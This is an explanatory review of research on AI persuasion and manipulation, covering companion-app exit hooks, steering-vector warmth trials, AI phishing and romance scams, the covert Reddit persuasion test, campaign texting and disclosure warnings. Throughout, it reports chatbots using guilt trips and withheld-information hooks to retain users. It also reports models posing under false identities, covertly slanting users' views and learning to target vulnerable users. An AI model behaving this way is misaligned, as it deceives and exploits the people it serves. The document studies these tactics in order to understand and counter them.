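The hook was the most effective line in the first experiment, yet it did no measurable damage to the app's reputation in this one. The neutral reply is rather curt, which may have made the hook look better by comparison, but that can't explain why the hook did so much better than the needy and coercive lines.

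Participants rated the hook as more manipulative than the neutral reply. De Freitas says in Karpas (2026), *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that people are "not very good at detecting" manipulation of this kind, but the ratings suggest that they detect it to some extent and don't hold it against the app. Noticing it may still help them, because perceiving manipulative intent makes people less likely to stay in the conversation out of curiosity, according to a 2026 summary of the research in HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt*.

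Resentment is therefore a poor test of manipulation. People may not resent a manipulative line that works on them. They may also resent a companion that bluntly tells them they talk too much about themselves, even though that isn't manipulative. In the final experiment, the negative tone of the restraint and pressure lines predicted intent to leave about as well as perceived manipulation did, so some of the resentment was probably a reaction to rudeness.

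Lack of enjoyment isn't a reliable sign of manipulation either, though De Freitas and colleagues treat it as one. Someone might stay to hear a useful warning without enjoying it, and Sabour and colleagues' chatbots manipulated people with flattery and promises of happiness.

It is more useful to ask whether the hook refers to anything real, as we did with versions 3 and 4. Suppose the training firm runs a careers chatbot. Maya types that she is going to bed, and it replies that there is one thing about health care jobs it hasn't told her. If there is no such thing, the reply is as deceptive as the fake survey. Even if there is, Maya has already said she wants to stop, which she hadn't done when version 3 arrived.

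She might lose only a minute and a half. But a firm that trained its chatbot on session length and removed whatever users complained about would tend to keep the hook and drop the guilt trips. msg global, which employs one of the paper's authors, in effect recommends this on its blog, advising businesses to favour "positive, polite, curiosity-driven prompts" over coercive ones. De Freitas told Karpas that the tactics people don't notice may be the most pernicious, and suggested that regulators decide which of them are acceptable.

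### Hooks in everyday use

People may come to resent the hook after seeing it repeatedly. In March 2026, ChatGPT users on Reddit complained about answers that ended in teasers. MediaCat UK's *ChatGPT ramps up Chatbait* describes a reply about a haircut that ended by mentioning a "very specific mistake" stylists make, without saying what it was. TechRadar reports that OpenAI has taken steps to reduce "teaser-style phrasing" after a backlash. The complaints don't show how common the teasers were or how most users felt about them, but they suggest that an experiment with a single hook could underestimate resentment.

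Researchers can also look for such hooks without waiting for complaints. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) has a language model check an assistant's replies for unrequested "engagement hooks", including guilt language and cliffhangers. Cliffhangers include "deliberately withholding information that could be given at once". The cliffhanger category fills a gap in Google DeepMind's list of eight cues and would probably catch the "one more thing" line.

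Chatbots can keep a conversation going by asking questions, without withholding anything. *What Makes a Question Curious?* (2026) finds that when models asked users curious questions, the users' later messages tended to show more engagement, such as exploratory questions of their own, though the pattern varied between conversation datasets. Questions can also become a burden. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), people who used companions described "endless coaxing", in which every reply ended with another question. One man told his companion that he felt low, and then that its words had helped. The companion responded by asking him to describe the feeling in more detail.

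The apps' wider design can serve similar aims. *Playing Games with My Heart* recorded and annotated the interfaces of five popular companion apps and found substantial dark patterns, along with features borrowed from games.

### A month with a warmer chatbot

A companion app's goodbye message affects users within seconds, but attachment takes longer to develop. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) followed people for four weeks. They varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its user, for example by joking, claiming feelings and experiences, confiding in the user and returning the user's interest.

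They controlled this from inside the model. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, called activations, before it produces each word. The researchers trained a "steering vector", a fixed list of numbers that makes replies more relationship-seeking when added to the activations:

steered activations = original activations + λ × v

Here v is the vector and λ is the dose. The researchers used five doses, from −1 (cold and formal) through 0 (the ordinary model) to +1 (extremely warm). Unlike written instructions, the vector kept working when simulated users asked the model to change its manner. The researchers estimated that the median model released in 2025 behaved like a model given a dose of 0.28.

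In the main trial, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk to a steered version of Meta's open model Llama-3.1-70B for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers randomly assigned the dose, the subject (personal matters or politics) and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations.

In the first session, participants rated the warm models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had narrowed to 4 points because the warm models had become less engaging and the cold ones more so. Participants never found the warm models more helpful.

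Attachment rose over the month in every group, even as participants felt less understood. Each week, they rated how sad they were that their conversations had finished. These ratings averaged 6 points higher with warm models and also rose slightly faster with them. But most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access, so some of it may reflect the approaching end rather than a steadily deepening bond.

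At the end of the study, Kirk and colleagues told participants that the servers would be shut down and let them either say goodbye to the chatbot or finish immediately. Saying goodbye took extra time but earned no extra pay. Even so, 44% said goodbye, and participants' odds of doing so were about twice those of people in a separate study who had talked to the chatbot only once. On average, though, participants said goodbye to cold models about as often as to warm ones.

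The researchers also sorted participants by whether their liking for the chatbot and their sadness at stopping had gone up or down. Both rose for 45.2%. For 23.0%, sadness rose while liking fell, which the researchers call a sign of dependency. They estimate one additional case of this pattern for every 23 people who use a warm model instead of a cold one. That estimate and their reported odds ratio imply rates of about 25% with a warm model and 21% with a cold one, so most people who showed the pattern with a warm model would probably have shown it with a cold one. The sorting also counted a tiny change the same as a large one. There was one extra case for every 11 people who discussed personal matters with a warm model, compared with people who discussed politics with a cold one.

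Warm models slightly improved people's mood after each conversation, but over the month they had no detectable effect on emotional health, loneliness or social connection. They also increased people's interest in seeking AI companionship in future by about 6 points. Most of these effects were strongest at a dose of 0.5, and people found the warmest models off-putting. Whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations made no difference to how engaging or likeable people found it, another sign that personal data can matter less than senders expect.

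The trial tested relationship-seeking, which needn't involve manipulation, and the researchers didn't script guilt trips or hooks. However, their definition of relationship-seeking included claims of lived experience, which a language model doesn't have. After a month, people who had talked to warm models were somewhat more inclined to believe AI systems are conscious. If they became attached partly because they believed the models' claims of lived experience, trickery theorists would have grounds to object to the warmth, however pleasant it was.

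A firm that chose between the models after one conversation would see the full 11-point advantage but miss its decline and people's growing sadness at stopping. If the firm measured success by how often people came back, it might mistake that sadness for satisfaction.

### People who are already attached

De Freitas and colleagues tested goodbye lines on paid participants who had chatted with Jessie for at most 15 minutes. That may be why guilt had no effect, since people seldom feel guilty about leaving someone they have just met. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) predicts that appeals to a companion's distress will keep people chatting longer the more attached they are to the companion. An experiment could test this by first building attachment through repeated conversations, as Kirk's trial did, and then varying the goodbye lines.

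Logs from heavy users offer only indirect evidence. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined conversations from users, some of whom had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with chatbots in a few months. On average, conversations continued more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages. Romance may have kept those users talking, or it may have come up mainly with users who would have talked at length anyway.

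## Evidence from fraud, covert field tests and campaigns on harm at scale

A companion app already has the user's attention when she says goodbye. A firm or fraudster writing to strangers has to get their attention first, and most will ignore the message. Automation makes this less of an obstacle, because a sender that can write to everyone for almost nothing needs very few responses.

### Cheap messages and tiny response rates

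Suppose the training firm makes $1,000 profit on each course it sells, and a copywriter paid $30 an hour takes ten minutes to write each personal invitation. One invitation then costs $5. If one recipient in 10,000 buys the course, 100,000 invitations cost $500,000 and earn back $10,000. If a language model writes them for a tenth of a cent each, they cost $100 and the firm ends up $9,900 ahead. On average, a message pays for itself when

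chance of a sale × profit per sale > cost of the message

To break even, the firm has to persuade at least one recipient in 200 if it uses the copywriter, but only one in a million if it uses the model.

Language models also make it cheap to continue a conversation after someone replies. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) estimate in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* that the computing for a political conversation with a chatbot costs about five cents. At that price, the firm could answer everyone who wrote back to ask about instalments.

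The sum leaves out complaints, unsubscribed readers and damage to the firm's reputation. A fraudster using false names can ignore most of these, so cheap messages probably help fraudsters more than they help honest firms.

Outsiders also struggle to see what a sender is doing when every recipient gets a different text. If Maya showed version 5 to a consumer group, its staff couldn't tell whether the firm had sent something similar to ten people or ten thousand, and they wouldn't get the same message by signing up. Heiding and Lermen (2025) point out in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* that many email filters look for patterns known from earlier scams, which a model can avoid by wording each email differently. They add that a malicious message can be identical to a legitimate one, as the hooks in versions 3 and 4 are.

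### Phishing tests

A phishing email impersonates a trustworthy sender to make people click a link or hand over information. In an early test of AI phishing, described in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Fred Heiding and colleagues used software that gathered information about each target and wrote an email to match. Of the recipients, 54% clicked the link, the same share as for emails by human experts. The share rose only to 56% when a person helped the AI, and it was 12% for arbitrary phishing emails.

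The test is now mainly of historical interest. It divided 101 people into four groups, so the true rates for AI and experts could differ by more than 20 percentage points even though the measured rates were equal. The gap between 54% and 12% also combines the effects of tailoring and better writing.

Heiding and Lermen later sent one to three AI-written emails to each of 108 older volunteers in California. Twelve people (11%) clicked, though with a sample this small the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 18%. The researchers sent no human-written emails for comparison, so the result doesn't show that AI made the emails more dangerous. A click led only to a page explaining the study, so it's unclear how many people would have gone on to lose money. But the volunteers knew they were in a study about emails and may have been warier than usual. One person who clicked, an 85-year-old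 retired doctor, had recently almost lost money in a real phishing scam, but his bank declined the transaction.

Of the 268 emails, 12 succeeded, or about 4.5%. That is a high rate for a sender who can keep trying. If every email had the same independent chance of success, sending twenty to each person would catch about 60% of people. The true figure would be lower because some people never click and others learn from the first attempt.

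### Romance scams

Romance scams depend on a desire that builds up over weeks. The scammer befriends or courts someone by text and then leads them into a fake cryptocurrency investment. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed five victims and 145 insiders from scam compounds in Southeast Asia for *Love, Lies, and Language Models*. Most of the insiders were low-level workers, and most of those had been trafficked. One survivor had posed as a successful businesswoman in her thirties who "longed for love". Someone who falls for such a character wants company, a desire most people would stand by on reflection, but as with version 4, the companion they want doesn't exist.

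The researchers mapped one operation in Myanmar with about 300 staff. About 87% of the staff found and befriended victims, and managers handled the money. The paper's abstract applies the 87% to scam labour in general, but one operation is limited evidence for that. The interviews suggest that much of the work everywhere is scripted chat, which a language model could take over. Insiders said that scam organisations already used language models, for example to translate.

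Gressel and colleagues had 22 people text for a week with two partners they believed were human, one of whom was actually a language model. Participants trusted the model more, and roughly ten of them (46%) complied with the model's requests, compared with four (18%) for the human's. Although the sample was small, the experiment is unusual in measuring trust over a week and in testing people who didn't expect to be talking to an AI.

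Three widely used safety filters detected none of the romance-scam conversations. The researchers think this is mainly because friendly, supportive messages look harmless, and they are harmless unless someone is using them to prepare a theft. The training firm's three months of honest careers emails, sent to make Maya believe version 4, would pass the filters for the same reason.

Befriending someone takes up workers' time, so scam compounds screen for people who seem lonely and have money to take. If a model handled the conversations, the compounds would have less reason to pass over poorer people. A syndicate could then profit from many small thefts as well as a few large ones, though this doesn't show that any has done so.

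### How much of the loss is due to AI

Americans aged 60 and over reported losing nearly $4.9 billion to online fraud in 2024, according to FBI figures cited by Heiding and Lermen. More than 147,000 people in that age group reported being victims, so the average loss was about $33,000. The total covers every kind of online fraud, and it can't be divided into losses with and without AI because victims usually have no way of knowing whether AI wrote the messages.

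Trends in fraud don't isolate AI's effect either. Reports of high-loss impersonation scams among older Americans grew more than fourfold between 2020 and 2024, but that period began well before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Gressel and colleagues estimate that more than $75 billion in stolen cryptocurrency was laundered through scam-linked accounts over four years, and the compounds they describe took their share of it mostly with human labour. Fraud that exploits trust and desire does enormous damage and now involves AI, but nobody can yet reliably estimate how much AI has added.

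### The covert test on Reddit

The best-known covert test of AI persuasion took place on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly used anonymous accounts to post replies written by language models. For some of the replies, another model first guessed the original poster's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts. Users publicly credit replies that change their minds, and the researchers used these credits to measure success.

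Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, reports that the accounts ranked at the 98th percentile of real users. In OpenAI's own evaluation, where contractors rated written arguments, GPT-4o had reached only about the 78th. The contractors were judging arguments, whereas the forum's users were reporting changes in their own views, so the two figures measure different things.

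The AI also wrote under false identities, posing as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. People take invented experience as testimony, so it can persuade them in a way that an argument can't. Because the messages included these lies, it is impossible to tell how much of the 98th-percentile result came from them, how much from good arguments and how much from tailoring.

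When the test came to light in 2025, the forum's moderators and many others condemned it, and the researchers dropped the study. The users had agreed to debate strangers but not to be experimented on, and the forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments. The false identities were worse, because they drew on people's sympathy for victims of abuse. A reply from an invented rape victim is manipulative on nearly every account of manipulation, even if its conclusion is true.

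Linch agrees that the study was unethical but thinks this makes it more realistic, because people who use AI to persuade illegitimately won't follow research ethics either. That is a fair point about the lying, but the setting was less typical, because people go to r/ChangeMyView to hear why they might be wrong.

### The search for effects in elections

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked at the American midterm elections of November 2026 for the effects we would expect if AI can persuade so well, and found hardly any. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans, who did about 90% of that spending, lost badly, and polls in key races had underestimated the Democrats by about four points. In Tadepalli's view, foreign influence operations have done little better. None of the five operations in OpenAI's first report on the subject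 scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they had spread, and some used ChatGPT to reply to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

The election result is weak evidence. Republicans might have done even worse without the advertisements, and the laboratory effects are largest for conversations, whereas these were advertisements made with AI. OpenAI's first report also dates from 2024, when models were much weaker.

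Chatbots can hold thousands of text-message conversations with voters in a day, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*. But Tadepalli reports that one campaign told the broadcaster that only 1.7% of the voters it targeted responded, and that 10–20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. Out of 10,000 voters, that is 170 who replied and 17 to 34 who stayed that long. A partner at Vector Political, which sells this service, gave somewhat similar figures in NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026). The firm had sent 2.5 million texts and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one for every hundred texts.

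Tadepalli's explanation is that participants in experiments volunteer their attention, while a canvasser has to speak before the door shuts. Simon adds that changing a view someone already holds is even harder. Linch weighs the laboratory results against the apparent lack of impact and, with moderate uncertainty, places current AI between an average person and an average professional persuader. The sociologist Robb Willer, who studies AI persuasion, suspects there is a ceiling on how far people can be persuaded. Huxiu's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese article on a news feature in *Science*, reports his view that thousands of years of practice may have brought persuaders closer to that ceiling than to the floor.

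### What it costs to persuade a voter

In two experiments by Chen and colleagues with more than 10,000 people, a chatbot changed opinions about as much as a campaign video did. On whether undocumented immigrants should pay the lower college fees charged to state residents, both raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately, and about 5 points remained five weeks later. The researchers then estimated what it would cost to get people to watch the video or chat with the bot.

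| Way of reaching voters | Cost per view or conversation | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video advertisement that viewers can't skip | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |
| Chat advertised on Meta's platforms | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| The same, with $1 for taking part | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Chat with members of a paid survey panel | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |

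Each price in the last column is the cost of one view or conversation divided by the chance that it persuades someone. For the video, that is $0.05 ÷ 0.0005 = $100.

The estimate that chatbots persuade voters more cheaply than video depends on how Chen and colleagues adjusted for people paying less attention to advertisements at home. They reduced the video's effect to 1% of what they had measured but left the chatbot's at 100%. The 1% was the lowest guess among 12 experts, whose median guess was 14%. At 14%, the video costs about $7 per persuaded voter. Reducing the chatbot's effect to 14% as well would raise its cost to between $340 and $530. That reduction may be too large, since someone who has chosen to chat is probably paying more attention than someone waiting for an advertisement to end. Even so, the estimate doesn't show that chatbots are cheaper, and the researchers acknowledge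 that they may have overstated the chatbot's effect.

The other difficulty is getting enough people to talk to the chatbot. The advertisement offering $1 reached 8,253 people, and 73 of them said at least two things to it. At that rate, showing the advertisement to 130 million Americans would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the journal version of the paper, published in 2026, gave almost the same prices and reached the same conclusion, that traditional methods were still easier to use at scale.

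### Replies to the sceptics

The sceptics' best evidence concerns politics, where a sender has to persuade many people. A reply rate of 1.7% is disappointing for a campaign that has to win a majority. It would be excellent for the training firm, which breaks even on one sale in a million messages, and good for a fraudster who takes $33,000 from each victim. Tadepalli's argument covers only political and social media persuasion, so it doesn't conflict with the evidence from fraud.

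Getting people to start a conversation also matters less when they have already started one, and many people already ask chatbots about the news, products and their own problems. A company that controlled the chatbot could influence them without first inviting them to talk. In an experiment that Huxiu describes, an AI quietly recommended one of two books, and 68% of people chose that book, compared with the 50% expected from random choice. Little was at stake in that choice, so the result may be a weaker guide to decisions such as whether to pay $4,000 for a course.

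People may also put up less resistance to an AI. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes studies in which participants discussed questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants thought they were talking to a person. Those who thought it was an AI argued back less, apparently because they saw no point in trying to change its mind, and were persuaded more. However, Chen and colleagues found that a chatbot discussing immigration was equally persuasive whether it called itself a human or an AI, perhaps because people argue back against anyone on a subject they care about.

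These replies show that low response rates can't rule out serious harm, especially from senders who need only a few victims, but they don't show that AI has already changed an election.

### Could curiosity get more conversations started?

If the main limit on AI persuasion is getting people to start and continue a conversation, a curiosity hook addresses that limit. An invitation like version 3 or 4 could matter more than any improvement in the arguments that follow.

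Chen and colleagues' cost data support the first half of this. They spent $3.68 on each unpaid conversation, of which five cents went to running the model and the rest to buying attention. A free model would have saved about 1%. An advertisement that drew twice as many people for the same money would have cut the cost per conversation to about $1.87, and the cost per persuaded voter from $74 to $37, if the additional people were as easy to persuade.

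The terms of an invitation can make that much difference. Offering $1 for taking part got the researchers nearly four times as many conversations per dollar of advertising, though they then had to pay the participants. The evidence that appealing to curiosity attracts people is weaker. In the headline experiments, teasing wording brought small gains at best. There is stronger evidence that curiosity can keep a conversation going, but the "one more thing" hook worked on people who were already talking to the companion.

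Campaigns already try to provoke a first reply. NPR reports that people usually write the opening text and an AI chatbot takes over once someone answers. Convos, which provides such chatbots, advises campaigns to say a sentence, introduce themselves and ask a question. This is an ordinary way to start a conversation, and asking a question need not involve withholding information.

The evidence does not show whether getting more people to reply out of curiosity also changes more opinions or purchases. People who reply out of curiosity may leave once they have their answer, or resist more when they discover what the sender wants. They may also be easier to persuade, if they hold no firm view. Researchers could test this in a field trial by randomly sending people either a plain or a curiosity-raising invitation to the same kind of conversation, then asking everyone, including those who never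 replied, about their views or purchases some weeks later. If 0.9% of people started a conversation after a plain invitation, the researchers would need roughly 50,000 people in each group to detect a one-fifth increase in that rate, and far more to detect the resulting effect on opinions.

Until someone runs such a trial, the argument is a good reason to watch how senders write their invitations, but it isn't evidence that curiosity has made AI persuasion effective at scale.

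### Losses to individuals and losses to everyone

A person who falls for a manipulative message can lose money, and victims of romance scams also lose someone they thought they loved. People who don't respond lose a little time. If each of the training firm's 100,000 recipients spends five seconds on the invitation, that adds up to about 139 hours so that the firm can sell ten courses. The firm doesn't pay for that time, so it has no reason to send fewer messages.

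Dishonest messages also harm people who never received them. Stefanie Party, a voter in Ohio, told NPR that she gets up to five political texts a day, often in the style of clickbait, and that even if an AI claimed to be giving her good information she would have "no idea who's on the other side". An honest campaign that texts her has to overcome suspicion that other senders caused. Similarly, if people in Maya's position learn from version 4 to delete every careers email, the firm that sends version 1 will lose readers, and some of them will miss a useful talk. The evidence for this is indirect, but it fits the experiment in which people trained to spot clickbait seemed to become suspicious of headlines in general.

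The damage is also likely to fall unevenly. The scam compounds choose people who seem lonely, and in simulations a chatbot trained on users' ratings learned to single out the 2% of users who would rate harmful advice highly. A few lonely or frightened people could therefore lose their savings while the average effect stayed small.

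## Surveys and experiments on disclosure and warnings

If manipulation is by definition hidden influence, then influence stops being manipulation once people know about it. Researchers can test whether it also stops working.

Maya could learn several things about version 5: that a language model wrote it, that software tailored it to her, how the software detected her fear, that the firm wants to sell her a course, and that there was no survey. Experiments have mostly studied the first two, along with warnings that a chatbot may be trying to persuade.

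### Labelling a message as written by AI

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) had 1,601 Americans read a message supporting one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. GPT-4o wrote all the messages. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model wrote the message, told others that a human policy expert wrote it, and told the rest nothing about who wrote it.

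Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. It rose by 0.11 points more with the AI label than with no label (95% interval from 1.73 points less to 1.96 points more), so the label could have removed up to about a fifth of the effect. About 95% of the people who saw the AI label believed it, so disbelief can't explain why the label made so little difference.

This is a weak test of the hidden-influence account, though. The messages openly argued for a policy, and the researchers had corrected factual errors in them. If the arguments didn't depend on who had written them, readers had little reason to reconsider when they learned who had. Calling the model an expert may also have made its messages more persuasive.

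Other experiments have given mixed results. The review *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes one in which people judged arguments less persuasive when a label attributed them to AI rather than to a human, especially a human expert. In another, the label made little difference to the persuasiveness of messages matched to the reader's personality. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 study by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, which found that AI can still sway people after a label or a warning about bias.

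### When people stop arguing back

An AI label may even help the persuader. In Tomaino's study, participants who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less. They disagreed openly less often, used fewer words such as "but" and "however", and gave fewer reasons for their own view.

Tomaino traces this to a belief that AI is harder to persuade than a person. People in pilot studies rated it that way, and many said that it had no real opinions or that its position was fixed in advance. Arguing strengthens what people already believe by making them think of reasons for it, so those who don't bother to argue with an AI lose that protection against persuasion.

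If this explanation is right, the AI's advantage should shrink whenever people have a reason to argue. It shrank when the researchers told participants that the AI could change its mind, and again when they gave participants the goal of persuading it. The advantage also disappeared when participants read a message they couldn't answer, which fits what Gallegos and colleagues found with written messages. So an AI label might have no effect on Maya's email, but it might make her easier to persuade if it appeared on the firm's sales chatbot.

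People may also trust AI's motives too much. According to Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, Tormala and Lu found that people are more open to messages opposing their views if they think an AI wrote them, because they consider AI better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading. That last belief would be wrong about a chatbot that a firm set up to sell courses.

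The label doesn't always have this effect, even in conversation. ScienceUpFirst's *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports an experiment with nearly 1,000 people in which AI dialogues weakened belief in conspiracy theories whether participants thought their partner was human or AI. Chen and colleagues found a similar result with their immigration chatbot.

### Warning people before a conversation

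A warning about a chatbot's purpose seems to work better than a label. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested such a warning in two experiments with a total of 3,208 Americans. Before a political conversation with a chatbot, some participants read that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, and that people can prompt them "to persuade or manipulate". The chatbot then argued against the participant's view.

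The researchers estimate that the warnings reduced the change in people's views by 48%, with a 95% interval from 37% to 59%, but the exact share is less certain than that interval implies. In raw points, the reduction averaged about 2 on a 100-point scale, or roughly a quarter of the 8.4-point average shift without a warning. The two calculations weight topics differently. Some of the 8.4 points may also have had nothing to do with the chatbot, since people who give an extreme answer often give a milder one the second time. If so, the warnings removed a larger share of the chatbot's real effect. But the researchers assigned the warnings at random, so the reduction itself is well supported.

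In the second experiment, some participants also learned which side the chatbot would take. Knowing this had no detectable further effect, perhaps because a political chatbot's aim becomes obvious after a reply or two. In version 4, the firm's aim becomes obvious only in the last twenty minutes of the talk.

General trust in AI didn't fall detectably after the warnings, which is reassuring, but the experiments don't show whether people resisted bad arguments more than good ones. A warning that made people ignore sound advice as often as propaganda would do harm as well as good.

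There is less evidence on telling people something partway through. The headset experiment did so, but its result is hard to interpret.

### Open and secret persuasion compared

A company could give its chatbot a slant without warning users. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, with 3,160 registered voters who used a chatbot for everyday tasks. One group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's opinion of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. Another group used an ordinary chatbot for the same eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

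The secret campaign moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, which would shift a hypothetical vote by about 1 percentage point. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, which would shift the vote by about 21 points.

The groups also got very different amounts of persuasion, so the tenfold difference in effect can't be attributed to openness alone. Four in ten people in the secret group never came across the subject, even after the researchers added features to bring it up. When the secret chatbot did raise it, it typically devoted 54 words to it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. A hidden slant can work when the subject is sure to come up. When Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that had secret instructions to favour it, opinions moved by 0.17 standard deviations, and a smaller effect remained three weeks later.

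The open conversation still counts against the idea that influence stops working once people notice it. Its participants were far more likely than people who had chatted about autumn to think the chatbot was trying to persuade them, but it changed many of their minds anyway. Users of the secret chatbot became slightly more suspicious of it and slightly less willing to keep using it.

### Warning people about targeting

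Maya could be warned that Version 5 is fitted to her state of mind. The closest test of such a warning is Carrella, Simchon and colleagues' *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (2025). The researchers chose people who scored especially high or low on openness to experience and showed each person 15 real political adverts from Facebook. Five of the adverts didn't suit the person's openness. The other ten did, and five of those came with a pop-up warning. In the later studies, the warning read, in part, "This advertisement appears to be written in a style tailored to appeal to you."

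The table shows how persuasive people rated the adverts, out of 5.

| Study | Participants | Not targeted | Targeted, no warning | Targeted, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 666 | 2.47 | 2.68 | 2.66 |
| Second | 432 | 2.59 | 2.74 | 2.71 |
| Third | 669 | 2.65 | 2.84 | 2.76 |

The warning lowered the ratings slightly in all three studies, but only the third reduction was statistically significant, and barely so. Carrella and colleagues conclude that the warning had no meaningful effect, because all three reductions were small enough to count as practically zero under their threshold of about 0.13 points. But targeting added only 0.15 to 0.22 points, so a warning could have removed more than half of that advantage and still counted as having no meaningful effect. By their own estimates, the warning removed about an eighth of the advantage in the first study and over a third in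 the third. The paper's title makes the safer claim that warnings fail to eliminate the advantage.

The design may also have hidden some of the effect. Participants knew that the pop-up marked only some of the targeted adverts, so they may have been wary of the unmarked ones too.

The wording may also have been a problem. Carrella and colleagues suggest that some participants took the pop-up as confirmation that the advert suited them. Someone who has just lost her job could hear "we chose this for you" as a recommendation. But the first study's pop-up also explained the dangers of targeting, and it did no better than the others.

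### Which kinds of tailoring people accept

Turow and colleagues reported in 2009 that Americans rejected tailored advertising, and Carrella and colleagues conclude from that survey and later ones that people dislike targeting in general and political targeting most of all. People are more willing to accept targeting based on information they gave a platform themselves than on information the platform inferred from their behaviour or collected by tracking them across websites. By that standard, more people would accept version 2, which uses a box Maya ticked, than version 5.

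These attitudes can affect how people respond. Tami Kim, Kate Barasz and Leslie John found in 2019 that adverts became less effective when people learned that the advertiser had used information inferred about them or obtained from other websites. Another reason Carrella's pop-ups did so little may be that participants knew their personality scores came from questionnaires, one of the more acceptable sources. A pop-up revealing that software had inferred their private worries from their posts might have put more of them off.

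Even so, what people object to can still persuade them. Carrella's participants rated targeted adverts as more persuasive even when a warning told them about the targeting. Part of the explanation may be the "acceptability gap" that Kozyreva and colleagues described after surveying people in Germany, Britain and the United States in 2021. People find personalised services more acceptable than the collection of personal data that those services need, and an advert shows them only the service.

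Someone can find an advert persuasive and, without contradicting herself, think the advertiser should not have known so much about her.

### Training people to recognise persuasion

People who learn to spot targeted adverts can use that skill without needing a warning to appear at the right moment. In *Boosting people's ability to detect microtargeted advertising* (2021), Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues helped people notice adverts aimed at their personality by first giving them information about that personality. The researchers measured only detection, not whether the adverts became less persuasive.

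Fan and colleagues measured people's behaviour. They had 141 Americans play the part of a language model in training by predicting words, imitating sample answers and choosing the replies that would earn a reward. The lessons included examples of emotional appeals and personalisation. Another 133 people watched a video about the history of AI. Everyone then talked with one of three chatbots. The first asked for a donation to Save the Children, the second tried to get money from them by any means, and the third recommended hotels while favouring certain ones.

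The odds of going along with the chatbot were 42% lower after the training. If half of untrained people agreed, about 37% of trained people would. The sample was small, and the result only just reached statistical significance, with a 95% interval for the reduction from about 1% to 66%. The result also combines the three chatbots, and the trained group complied less with the charity's request as well as the dishonest one. Among those who paid, trained people gave more to the charity and less to the swindler, which may reflect better judgement, but this group was small.

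The hotel results are less encouraging. Trained people rated the hotel chatbot more ethical than untrained people did, even though it was steering them towards hotels marked "Featured". They may have learned to expect a hard sell and been relieved not to get one.

Jillian Fisher and colleagues found that politically biased chatbots shifted people's opinions after a few exchanges, and that users' knowledge of AI may reduce the effect, according to PsyPost's *Just a few chats with a biased AI*. But people who know more about AI differ from others in many ways, so their knowledge may not be the cause. Training can also make people suspicious of everything, as it may have done in Wasike's clickbait experiment.

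### What Maya would need to know, and when

A "Written with AI" label at the bottom of version 4 would be accurate but would hardly help Maya, because she would still expect a survey result and not know about the sale. A "Tailored to you" label on version 5 would be little better, and might make the message more attractive.

She could choose differently only if she knew the facts that the firm's method depends on. Version 3 discloses the hidden sale in one sentence, which is enough. It says that the talk ends with an offer of a $4,000 course. She needs to read this before she gives up her evening, because by the last twenty minutes she has already come and may be excited, tired or embarrassed to leave.

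For version 5, she would need to know that software had inferred from her posts that she was frightened about money, and that the firm picked 1 a.m. for that reason. The best place to tell her would be above the line about the rent, before that line can affect her. Carrella and colleagues cite misinformation research in which false claims kept influencing people even after they accepted a correction. This placement is still a guess, since none of these experiments compared early warnings with late ones. They also didn't test a warning on someone lying awake and worried, who may be in no state to use it.

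The invented survey is harder to deal with, because a firm that would make one up won't admit it. Maya would need a way to check, such as a link to the questions and results, or confirmation from someone who had already looked at them.

Warnings from other people don't depend on the firm's honesty. A job centre could tell everyone who has just lost work that free careers talks often end in an expensive offer, and that they should ask the price before they go. In Orchinik and Rand's experiments, a general warning like this did about as well as a specific one. The job centre's warning would also do fairly little harm to honest firms, since anyone following that advice would find the price already in version 1.

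## Laws and company rules on manipulative AI

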